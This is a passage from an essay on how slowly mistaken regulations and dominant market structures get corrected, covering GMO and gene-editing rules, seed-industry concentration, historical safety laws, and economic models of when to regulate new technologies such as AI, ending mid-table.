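The plaintiffs won only in part. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions*, the judge held that the law let USDA decide how to use its power over weeds, so the agency could probably adopt a similar rule if it explained itself better. The 99 or more plants it had already exempted kept their status, and the old rules applied again to all others.

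The old rules are still in force. In May 2026 USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether the department should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms, since decades of reviews had found no distinct risk. In November APHIS was taking comments on a petition for an engineered maize under the old procedure (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026). The agency began trying to replace the rules in the mid-2000s, so correction has taken about 20 years so far.

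NIH had faced lawsuits too. In 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and a separate suit was filed to block an experiment to measure the risks. NIH won the second case because its impact statement persuaded the court that the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. The long consultation kept the guidelines unchanged for 30 months, but it also made them hard to overturn.

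### Deadlock in the European Union

Since 1990, European law has treated genetic engineering itself as the reason for a review. A stricter law replaced the original in 2001. Each GMO needs its own approval before anyone can grow it or import it for food. The European Food Safety Authority, a scientific agency, assesses the application. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision, and representatives of the national governments vote on it.

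Approving or rejecting an application needs a qualified majority, 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's people. Abstentions do not count towards it. If Germany, Italy, Poland and Austria abstain, the other 23 governments can neither approve nor reject the application, even if they all agree, because those four countries have about 42 per cent of the population. The application then goes to an appeal committee, where the same governments usually vote the same way, and then back to the Commission, which decides alone. The Commission admitted in 2015 that this procedure, meant for exceptional cases, had become the usual one.

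In 2001, the American company Pioneer applied for approval for European farmers to grow its 1507 maize. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed the application, five supported it and four, including Germany, abstained. Under the voting weights of the time, 19 governments were not enough to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize, but it never did.

The procedure had already broken down once. In the late 1990s, soon after the scandal over infected beef had damaged confidence in food regulators, European consumers turned against GM food. The last approvals under the 1990 law came in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in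 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. The moratorium had already ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import after the governments deadlocked on it.

Since then the Commission has approved many GM products for import, mostly for animal feed, but European farmers can still plant only one GM crop, a maize approved in 1998 and grown mainly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation on their own territory, and 17 countries did so for all or most of it. Each permit expires after ten years unless the EU renews it, much like a law with a sunset clause, but the permit requirement itself has no end date.

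### The 2018 ruling and the new law

Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the 2001 law exempted the resulting plants. Gene editing, especially with the CRISPR method described in 2012, can make a similar small change at a chosen place in the genome without adding foreign DNA. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full GMO approval, while plants with hundreds of random mutations needed none. The ruling was a reasonable reading of what legislators had meant, but they had written the law eleven years before CRISPR appeared.

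The Commission concluded in 2021 that the law no longer suited some of these plants, and proposed a new one in 2023. Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. Their seed bags must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify. The old approval procedure still applies to Category 2, which covers everything else.

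The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it does not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission is still deciding what evidence a breeder must supply. In September, *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) argued that the criteria for category 1 are inadequate. On the other side of the debate, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti regret in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simpler route. Older GMOs gained almost nothing, and GMWatch, which opposes GM food, notes in *Review 606* that the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on them.

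England, no longer bound by EU rules after Brexit, passed its own law on gene-edited plants in 2023 and put it into effect in 2025. The High Court has since allowed a challenge to the decision not to require labels, so this faster correction could also be undone.

### Why the NIH guidelines moved

| | NIH guidelines | American plant-pest rules | EU approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend | NIH, advised by a committee | USDA, subject to the courts | Parliament and the national governments, on a Commission proposal |
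| Majority needed | Committee vote, then one official | None | Majority in Parliament and 55 per cent of governments with 65 per cent of the people |
| Fault recognised | Late 1976 | Mid-2000s | 2018, for gene editing |
| Correction | January 1979 | 2020, struck down in 2024 | July 2028, for some plants |
| Time to correction | 2 years | About 20 years so far | 10 years |

When the NIH committee accepted that K-12 was harmless, it exempted the whole class of experiments using it, thousands in all. European regulators assess each GMO separately, so a new kind of engineered maize gets no exemption even if fifty earlier kinds have clean records. Changing that would require a new law, and governments that cannot agree on approving a single kind of maize would have to agree to pass it.

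Failure to agree also had different results at NIH and in Europe. An NIH official could act on a divided vote, and research under the guidelines continued during the debate. In Europe a genetically engineered crop cannot be grown until it is approved, so opponents could block it with enough abstentions. In the 2026 reform, however, the voting rule helped supporters. Some members of the European Parliament tried at the last moment to add a near-ban on patents for gene-edited plants, which would have delayed the law, but amendments at that stage needed an absolute majority of all members, and these fell short.

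The European law on older GMOs persisted largely because Europeans wanted it to. Few of them saw any benefit in herbicide-tolerant maize, and many disliked it for reasons that no feeding trial would change. Lock-in requires a widely recognised fault, and Europeans have never agreed that the law's treatment of those crops is one. Public support is a weaker explanation for gene editing, because the European Commission called the law unsuitable for it seven years before most of the replacement applies.

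Laboratory research was also an easier subject than food. Scientists who had to follow the NIH guidelines sat on the committee, and consumers had no particular views on laboratory containment. The plant-pest rules are a useful comparison because they also cover crops. APHIS has granted well over a hundred petitions, and American farmers adopted GM crops quickly, so a rule that is very hard to amend can still let products through.

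### Seeds, traits and the cost of approval

When these rules began, hundreds of small companies were working on engineered crops, but few lasted. According to USDA economists, Bayer and Corteva sold 72 per cent of American maize seed and 66 per cent of soybean seed in 2018–20. In 1997, just after GM crops went on sale, their predecessors, Monsanto and Pioneer, had 56 and 38 per cent. Seed prices for the main GM crops rose by 463 per cent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for their harvests rose by 56 per cent, though the newer seeds also yielded more and saved on pesticide.

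Reason blames regulation, which it says cost more than $100 million for each new variety and drove out small firms. That figure is too high for the approvals themselves. A 2011 survey for the industry's trade association put the total cost of a new trait at $136 million, including the original research, of which $35 million was for regulatory work. A 2022 update put the total at $115 million and the regulatory work at $43 million. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated that approvals for an engineered maize cost $6 million to $15 million. The large companies supplied most of these numbers and had some reason to overstate them.

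Even $35 million in approval costs is a lot for a small crop. American farmers plant about 90 million acres of maize. If a new trait is used on a tenth of them for ten years, the approvals cost about 39 cents an acre each year. Lettuce covers only about 300,000 acres, so even a trait used on all of them for ten years would cost nearly $12 an acre each year. This probably explains why companies have engineered maize and soybeans many times but rarely vegetables. USDA also reported that small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of applicants under the quicker reviews of 2020 to 2024, which suggests that the cost had been keeping them away.

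But approval costs cannot explain who owns the seed industry as a whole. Hardly any vegetable seed is genetically modified, so its sellers had almost no approvals to pay for, but large companies still bought them. Monsanto bought Seminis, the largest vegetable seed company, in 2005. The maize seed market was already concentrated in 1997, when few GM varieties existed.

Patents explain more of the change in soybeans. Farmers used to save soybeans from one harvest to plant the next year, and universities bred many of the varieties. Once seeds contained a company's patented trait, the company could forbid farmers to save them and sue those who did. Companies that own several traits also license them to one another, which puts newcomers with nothing to trade at a disadvantage.

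Mergers concentrated the industry further, and governments could have blocked them. Monsanto bought several of the main American seed companies between 1996 and 1998. Dow merged with DuPont, Pioneer's owner, in 2017, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 after agreeing to sell about $9 billion of its businesses to BASF. Approval costs gave small firms a reason to sell, because a buyer with a regulatory department could do more with their inventions. These costs probably contributed to the concentration, but less than patents and permissive merger policy did.

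The new EU law may help separate these explanations, because it removes most of the approval cost for category 1 plants but leaves patents in place. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) describes this as the model the largest seed companies had long wanted. Parliament voted in 2024 to ban patents on such plants, but gave up the ban in return for a public record of patents, voluntary licensing and a study of the effects. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) adds that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed. If concentration increases or breeders cannot get access to patented material, the Commission may propose compulsory conditions, which Parliament and the national governments would have to approve. If approval costs were the main barrier, small European breeders should start releasing gene-edited varieties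 after July 2028.

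## The cases compared and how typical they are

Apart from the coupler law and the rules on genetic engineering, most of the rules described so far governed prices, licences or entry into a business. Safety rules for steamboats and the first motor vehicles add two examples of rules that were later corrected. The American steamboat laws were too weak at first, and Britain's Red Flag Acts were too strict.

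### Steamboats and red flags

In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after it left a landing at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or disappeared. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that July. Boats now needed a certificate from an inspector, but the act did not say what made a boiler safe or how many lifeboats were enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, explains that district judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in building steamboats. Many people who understood boilers had such an interest, so judges had few qualified candidates, and standards differed from place to place.

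In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a stricter act 33 days later. It listed approved boiler materials, specified safety equipment, and required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. But local officials still enforced the rules, and crews could still race. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis, killing over 1,700. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with power to write rules and limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard later took over its work, and Congress has not had to rebuild the system since.

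The 1838 steamboat act was not strictly an early rule, because steamboats had carried paying passengers since 1807 and their boilers had been exploding for years. The case is still useful because Congress tightened the steamboat rules twice, both times after a disaster, whereas the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA showed only how quickly officials could loosen a rule. Drug regulation was also slow to tighten. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required truthful labels, but makers did not have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it until Congress replaced the act in 1938.

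Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the Red Flag Acts, was a response to steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons, which frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. It required a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. According to Lindsey, carriage operators and railway companies lobbied for it. One member of Parliament objected that slower engines would obstruct traffic more, and thought ten miles an hour would be better in London.

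The act covered every vehicle moved by anything "other than Animal Power", so the light petrol cars of the 1880s came under rules meant for traction engines. Critics were ridiculing the restrictions by the 1870s, but it was 1896 before Parliament let cars travel at 14 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. The Germans Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced the petrol engine to the public between 1882 and 1886, so the law held back British petrol cars for only ten years or so. Lindsey reports the common view that the delay lost Britain its lead in making cars but does not try to prove it, and these dates give some reason to doubt it.

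### The cases in one table

A dagger marks a time that could change by ten years or more if the count started from a different but equally reasonable date.

| Case | Type | Time to correction | Cost | Completeness | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Baden gauges | Rule | A few years | Low, with little track to move | Complete | Trade with neighbours |
| Spanish gauge | Rule | Decades so far† | About $5 billion to convert it all | New high-speed lines only | Trade within Europe |
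| Russian gauge | Rule | About 160 years so far | Not estimated | None | Nothing yet |
| Australian gauges | Rule | 85 years (1897–1982)† | £12.1 million, by a 1913 estimate | Main routes only | National government built around the old lines |
| Steamboat Acts | Rule | Up to 33 years (1838–71)† | Over 1,700 lives in one wreck | Complete | Disasters |
| Red Flag Acts | Rule | 20 to 25 years (1870s–1896)† | Not estimated | Complete for cars | Lighter cars and lobbying by motorists |
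| American railway rates | Rule | 25 years (1955–80)† | Over $5 billion, net, to rescue Conrail | Most rates free, merger powers kept | Bankruptcies |
| Radio frequencies | Rule | 35 years (1959–94)† | Part of a loss of tens of billions of dollars | New commercial licences only | Need for revenue, failure of lotteries |
| First Computer Inquiry rules | Rule | About 10 years | Low | Complete | A second FCC inquiry |
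| Section 230 | Rule | 6 years so far† | Not estimated | One exception | Nothing yet |
| NIH guidelines | Rule | 2 years | Hearings and lawsuits | Nearly complete for K-12 | New evidence |
| American plant-pest rules | Rule | About 20 years so far† | Two withdrawn proposals, one lost lawsuit | Old rules back in force | Nothing lasting |
| EU law on gene editing | Rule | 10 years (2018–28) | Not estimated | Some plants only | A court ruling |
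| American telephone monopoly | Both | 35 years (1949–84)† | Two federal lawsuits | Equipment opened, local monopolies kept | The second lawsuit |
| European telephone monopolies | Both | 7 years in Britain, 11 in the EU† | Not estimated | Partial; British Telecom kept its local lines | The governments' own decision |
| British coal wagons | Both | Over 30 years (from 1915)† | Nationalised railways and mines | Complete | Nationalisation |
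| North American gauges | Market | About 20 years† | At least $1.2 million in the South | Nearly complete | Freight demand, leases and a cartel |
| Great Western gauge | Market | 47 years (1845–92) | Not estimated | Complete | Breaks of gauge with other lines |
| Google's search contracts | Market | 15 years so far | A lawsuit since 2020 | Limits on contracts, under appeal | Federal lawsuit |
| Facebook's acquisitions | Market | About 8 years (2012–20) | A failed lawsuit | Partial, purchases stand | TikTok |

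Dates of laws, lawsuits and conversions are matters of record, but nearly every starting date is a judgement about when a fault became widely recognised. In the radio case, other reasonable starting dates would change the 35-year figure to 22 or 67. The "Type" column is also a judgement, since hardly any case is purely one type or the other. The cost column is the least reliable because it mixes money from different centuries, some of its entries are harm done during the delay rather than the price of the change, and nobody has estimated several of them. Some corrections are too recent to judge fairly whether they are complete.

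The median time to correction is between 20 and 25 years for the 13 rules and between 15 and 20 years for the four market structures. This difference means very little, because one more case could reverse it and several cases have not yet been corrected. The range within each type is also much wider than the gap between the medians.

### What goes with slow correction

The size of the installed base explains the railway gauges well, including why the Dutch converted and Russia did not, but it explains the other cases poorly. American radio law took decades to change even though no physical network had to be rebuilt. European governments opened large telephone networks to competition within about ten years of deciding to, because competitors could use or bypass the old wires and nobody had to replace them. A large installed base matters most when the fault is in the equipment itself.

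Organised defenders better explain slow legal change. Truckers and broadcasters fought to keep valuable certificates and licences, while hardly anyone profited from strict containment of K-12 bacteria. But defenders can lose, as the established truckers did in 1980 once enough railways had failed.

The number of bodies that must agree probably matters as much. In most of the cases that took about ten years or less, one government, agency or official could make the decision. The need for agreement held up the Australian colonies for decades. On American railways, leases and a cartel reduced the number of separate decisions. A single decision-maker was not enough for Russia or the Great Western, which had a great deal of track, or for American radio, where Congress could have acted alone but for decades chose not to. The EU's telephone and gene-editing reforms needed many governments and still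 took only 11 and 10 years, so the obstacle can be overcome when most governments want roughly the same change.

New technology has been more effective at getting around dominant firms than around rules. TikTok got around Facebook's dominance, and microwave radio partly got around AT&T's. Rules often expanded to cover the new technology, as they did with trucks, petrol cars and gene-edited plants. The American plant-pest rules are the exception, because developers could avoid them by changing their method.

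Twenty cases are too few to separate the effects of four causes that often occur together. It is also easy to find an obstacle in a case once you know it was slow. These patterns are plausible explanations of particular histories, but larger samples are needed to show what usually happens.

### How long ordinary laws last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums after 1900. Small accidents such as the weather can decide a vote that close, so the policies that barely passed should be much like those that barely failed. Any large difference between the two groups decades later is then an effect of the vote. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

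A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed (some of which passed at a later attempt). The gap was already more than 40 points after 20 years, and it hardly varied with the policy's subject, political leaning or expected cost. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short account of the research from the Stanford institute IRISS, reports similar persistence in referendums abroad and in legislation from Congress. But those samples are smaller, and proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

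More than 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a hundred years later. A decision not to make a rule can therefore last about as well as a rule does, which weakens the idea that a government can safely wait because it can always act later. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same method on local votes about preserving land. It estimated that towns where a measure barely failed held about 0.5 more referendums, so supporters often try again, but by no means always.

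Freitas-Groff thinks the main reason policy outcomes last is fading attention. A proposal reaches the ballot when an unusual number of people care about it. Afterwards interest returns to normal, and nobody puts much effort into repealing the policy if it passed or reviving it if it failed. As this explanation predicts, policies were less likely to last if they had drawn more press coverage before the vote or directly affected more people. He found no sign that voters changed their minds, or that policies built up support over time.

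That last finding conflicts with the explanation that fits the railway regulator well, in which a rule creates groups that depend on it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) sets out a formal theory of this kind. People who benefit from a policy adapt to it, for example by investing in a business that needs it, and are then willing to pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it. On this theory, support should grow with time.

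Railway rates and radio licences fit Coate and Morris much better than Freitas-Groff. Presidents, cabinet committees and the FCC repeatedly asked Congress for reform, so officials had not forgotten these rules. The American telephone monopoly mostly fits Coate and Morris too, since cheap local service gave households a stake in it. Steamboat safety fits Freitas-Groff's attention account. Congress acted quickly after famous wrecks in 1838 and 1852, but did little for 14 years after the first and 19 years after the second, although boats kept exploding. The Red Flag Acts fit partly, because the people they harmed most were future motorists, and very few motorists existed yet to complain.

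Some cases fit neither. The cost of moving track kept the Russian gauge in place, and critics of Section 230 disagree about what should replace it. Europe's law on older GMOs has lasted through 25 years of intense public attention because much of the public likes it.

Both explanations can be true of the same law, because when the public loses interest, the people who still pay attention are mostly those with money at stake. Freitas-Groff's evidence is a much better guide to ordinary laws than a handful of histories, since it does not depend on anyone choosing memorable examples. But a typical ballot measure probably does not hand out rights that firms can sell for millions of dollars, and organised interests are the better explanation for rules that do.

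### How long leading firms last

*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) used archival records to identify the best-selling brand in 125 product categories in seven years between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost their position after a period that ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Leaders in food and household supplies were the safest, while those in clothing and durable goods were less secure than average. Leads were much shorter in recent decades, and a brand that lost its lead very rarely got it back.

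If leaders lost their position at a constant rate, 26 per cent would still be ahead after a century at the slow end of that range and 0.3 per cent at the fast end, compared with almost 80 per cent for laws.

Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, points out that whether 12 or 52 years is a long time depends on how long leaders would last by luck alone, which can be surprisingly long. Suppose a leader has 36 per cent of a market and its rival has 25 per cent. Each share drifts up or down at random, typically by 2.4 percentage points a year for the leader and 2 for the rival. Even though neither firm is better run, the rival has only about a one-in-three chance of catching up within 15 years.

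The sizes of those yearly movements follow a pattern Sutton found in the data, in which the variance of the yearly change in a firm's share is proportional to the share m. The change in the square root of m therefore has the same spread, σ, for large and small firms. This lets him measure the gap between a leader (share m₁) and its rival (share m₂) in standard units:

g = (√m₁ − √m₂) / (σ√2)

If only luck is involved, g follows a random walk, and the leader loses its position when g reaches zero.

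Sutton tested this on 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1999, choosing Japan because it had good data and very few mergers. Starting from the fifth year, the runner-up overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries. The number expected from luck alone was 14.7, with a 95 per cent range of 9.4 to 18.9, so this result is compatible with luck. Starting from other years, the number of changes fell below the range in two of four comparisons. Sutton also looked at 18 industries where the top two firms had already swapped places. By luck alone, about nine should have swapped again in the second half of the remaining years, but only five did. Leaders therefore seem to have lasted slightly longer than luck would explain. No new entrant overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries.

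If leaders kept losing their position at the rate of 11 out of 45 in 15 years, half would lose it in about 37 years, which is within the range for American brands. Sutton doubts that such averages reflect any general law. Makers of cash registers and of margarine both constantly brought out new products. Leadership in cash registers kept changing, but market shares in margarine hardly moved because rivals copied each successful product at once.

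*Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and Zimmermann, 2024) compares the 388 largest American manufacturing and mining companies of 1955 with those of 2018. Only 21 per cent of the 1955 companies were still on the list in 2018, another 21 per cent had become part of a company on it, and foreign firms had bought 22 per cent. Yet the median age of the largest industrial firms rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018, because companies from around 1900 kept replacing one another at the top. Of the 137 firms on the 2018 list that began between the 1880s and the 1910s, only 45 were on the 1955 list.

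They explain this with a model in which a new, large-scale production method becomes cheap to adopt and firms get better at it with practice. Firms that start at the right moment keep an advantage over later ones, although which of them leads depends on luck. Germany's largest manufacturers show a similar pattern, but Britain's do not, and neither do American retailers, whose median age changed much less. So a generation of firms can sometimes dominate for a century, though individual firms usually don't stay in the lead that long.

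### Why the two sets of numbers do not match up

The studies of laws and of firms measure different things, so they don't show that laws are several times as durable as market leaders. Freitas-Groff compares laws that barely passed with proposals that barely failed, and the effect of the vote is the gap between them, about 40 percentage points, not the 80 per cent. The studies of firms have no comparison group of companies that narrowly missed becoming leaders. Such companies would often have gained the lead later, so a comparison with them would probably show that winning early matters less than the raw figures suggest.

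Market leadership is also zero-sum, whereas a law can stay on the books for a century without displacing anything. Some laws survive because nobody uses them. A firm that falls to second place can still be very powerful.

A market can stay concentrated while its leaders change, as social media did after TikTok arrived. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found that the largest firms' share of sales had grown over the past century in economies across Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. Turnover among leading brands is therefore a poor guide to whether a concentrated industry will become less concentrated.

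Neither set of numbers measures time to correction, which starts from a recognised fault. Many of the laws still in force after a century are presumably good ones, and some of the brands that lost their lead may have deserved to keep it. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a particular law usually outlasts a particular market leader. This agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis's suspicion that legislation is harder to dislodge, but nobody has shown that early rules outlast early market structures.

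### Which cases become famous

The histories in the table are a biased sample. People write much more about a gauge that lasted a century or a telephone company that took two lawsuits to break up than about a licensing rule that an agency quietly fixed in its third year. Lindsey chose the steamboat and Red Flag Acts because they went wrong. This selection makes correction look slower than it normally is. It affects both types of case, since an industry that competition soon opened up rarely leads to a famous lawsuit.

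Relying on famous cases can also make correction look faster than it is. Famous rules get more attention, and in Freitas-Groff's data, policies that drew more attention lasted less well. Most of the famous bad rules in the table have at least partly changed, many within 35 years, while only about a fifth of the policies that barely passed a referendum were gone after a hundred years. A bad rule that nobody outside a small industry has heard of may stay in place. Nobody can say how common such rules are, because a rule is recorded as faulty only after someone complains loudly enough.

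## Models of when to regulate a new technology

The historical cases show how governments corrected mistakes they had already made, but a government deciding today has to weigh the risk of waiting when a technology needs strict rules against the risk of imposing them when it does not. Economists have recently built models of this choice, mostly with AI in mind. In some of them the best policy is to wait, and in others it is to act quickly. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how people discover a harm and whether anyone can still act by then.

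### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.

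They also assume that people learn about the danger just from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. A government can therefore learn while delaying adoption, and it loses only the extra output the technology would have produced.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

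Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain from switching, where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector. Its first part is the value of the old output the sector gave up, and its second is the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output, where δ is yearly damage as a multiple of that output. The discount rate ρ is how quickly future output loses value, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates for the new and old technologies.

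If δ is above 1, the loss becomes enormous as g_N approaches ρ, because the damage grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it. Faster growth in the technology can therefore justify adopting it more slowly. Delay also sacrifices relatively little in this case, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and damage of one to five times output. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, it should take almost 60. Adoption of the faster-growth technology should still start earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, so the extra caution applies to the more dangerous sectors. The 20 per cent figure is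 rough, and is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that harms everyone else. A government could tax each sector's use of the technology, or ban it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The argument for adopting faster-growing technologies more slowly depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

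### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that a technology's harms can be discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this equals first-period adoption as a share of possible adoption, so a government that allows no adoption learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

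Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful (with d larger than b), and w the weight on the second period. If the government can withdraw the technology, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b

The last term is there because the government keeps a safe technology and drops a harmful one. Full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + w)b / (d + wb). (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.)

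Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each period if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period is weighted at 0.9. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.25. If use in the first period reveals the harm and the government can then withdraw the technology, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 0.39. At 0.35, adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period but gains a weighted 0.585 in the second, because the government keeps the technology only if it is harmless.

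With the same values, Gans's formulas give these shares for first-period adoption:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | All | All | 69% | None |
| 0.28 | None | All | 42% | None |
| 0.35 | None | All | None | None |

The last column shows Gans's version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls lab learning. Here tests have an even chance of exposing a harmful technology before anyone adopts it. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, a government that cannot reverse adoption should wait if tests can reveal the danger, but allow more than two-thirds of possible adoption if only use can reveal it. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about learning.

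Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Experiments could settle whether the bacterium K-12 was dangerous, so it made sense for the NIH guidelines to start strict and loosen later. Gans argues that laboratory tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students might if AI wrote their essays. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still have wide effects later. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from early adoption, but leave this to future work.

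Gans leaves out the concentration of economic and political power because he doubts that learning about a technology would help much in dealing with such concentration. This is a large omission because established firms in the historical cases often decided what a government could change.

### When firms know more than the regulator

In a third kind of model, firms have information that the regulator lacks, so neither waiting nor adoption is the obvious way for the regulator to learn. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve an innovation. Several firms know how good their products would be, and the best product takes the whole market. The firms can make recommendations but cannot prove their claims.

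A newcomer earns nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product is harmful. A cautious regulator therefore ignores newcomers. The established firm already earns a profit, so it recommends the innovation only if it would win the market with something better than its current product. The regulator can trust that recommendation, but the established firm keeps quiet about good innovations that would let a rival replace it.

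More competition can then mean fewer approvals. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. With one firm, the regulator approves the innovation half the time. With five firms, at least one has a better product 97 per cent of the time, but the established firm has the best of them, and so recommends approval, only 19 per cent of the time. If there are enough competitors, a regulator who is less afraid of harm will start approving by default, and will then let some harmful products through instead of blocking good ones.

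Callander and Li cite FM radio. In the 1930s the established broadcaster RCA told the FCC that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The FCC restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade, and RCA profited from it. On this account, a regulator can favour an established company without being captured, because it has no better source of information.

One remedy Callander and Li propose is a temporary monopoly for the established firm, so that it gains something by recommending an innovation that will eventually displace it. Another is to let the firm buy the newcomer with the best product. Both would be risky if the established firm's power is itself the problem. The result also depends on firms being unable to provide hard evidence. A regulator that can demand test results or run small trials has much less need to trust anyone's recommendation, and Callander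 and Li say their model does not fit such cases.

### When the industry gains power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees with Gans that governments learn about a technology mostly from its use, but doubts that they will still be able to act on what they learn. As an industry grows, it gains money, employees and often public sympathy, which it can use to influence elected officials. He describes a race between policymakers learning about the technology and the industry gaining the power to block regulation. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

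Callander therefore differs from Gans on reversibility. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not, whereas in Callander's account it becomes harder to reverse as the industry grows. Callander gives no formal model, but his idea can be added to the numerical example above. Assume that use reveals the harm, and that the chance that the industry can block withdrawal equals the level of adoption. The best level of first-period adoption then falls from 100 to 53 per cent if the chance of harm is 28 per cent, and from 100 per cent to zero if it is 35 per cent.

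Callander proposes either giving one agency, preferably a new one, authority over AI early on, or separating the parts of the industry so that no firm has both the money and the popular support to dominate politics. The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was also a dedicated agency, is a reason to doubt the first proposal. He also hopes that a divided industry will reveal more through its lobbying, which is hard to reconcile with his model with Li, in which competition makes lobbying less informative.

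His argument is strongest for technologies that make firms very rich before their harms are clear. But it is one-sided, because he discusses the political power that industries gain from markets and says little about the power they gain from rules.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the comparison and are not estimates for any technology. Let p be the chance that a strict rule is needed. If the government waits and the rule was needed, the mistake costs

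D + qP

D is the harm done in the meantime, q is the chance that the industry can then block correction, and P is the cost if it does. If the government acts and the rule was not needed, the mistake costs

C + rB

C is the cost of complying in the meantime, r is the chance that nobody can repeal the rule, and B is the cost if it stays. Waiting costs p(D + qP) on average and acting costs (1 − p)(C + rB), so acting now is better when

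p > (C + rB) / (C + rB + D + qP)

Let C be 2, D be 3, B and P both be 20, and r and q both be 0.5. The loss from acting wrongly is then 12 and the loss from waiting wrongly is 13, so the government should act if the chance that it needs the rule is above 12 ÷ 25, or 0.48. The other rows of the table change only the values they list.

| Case | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of waiting wrongly | Act now if p is above |
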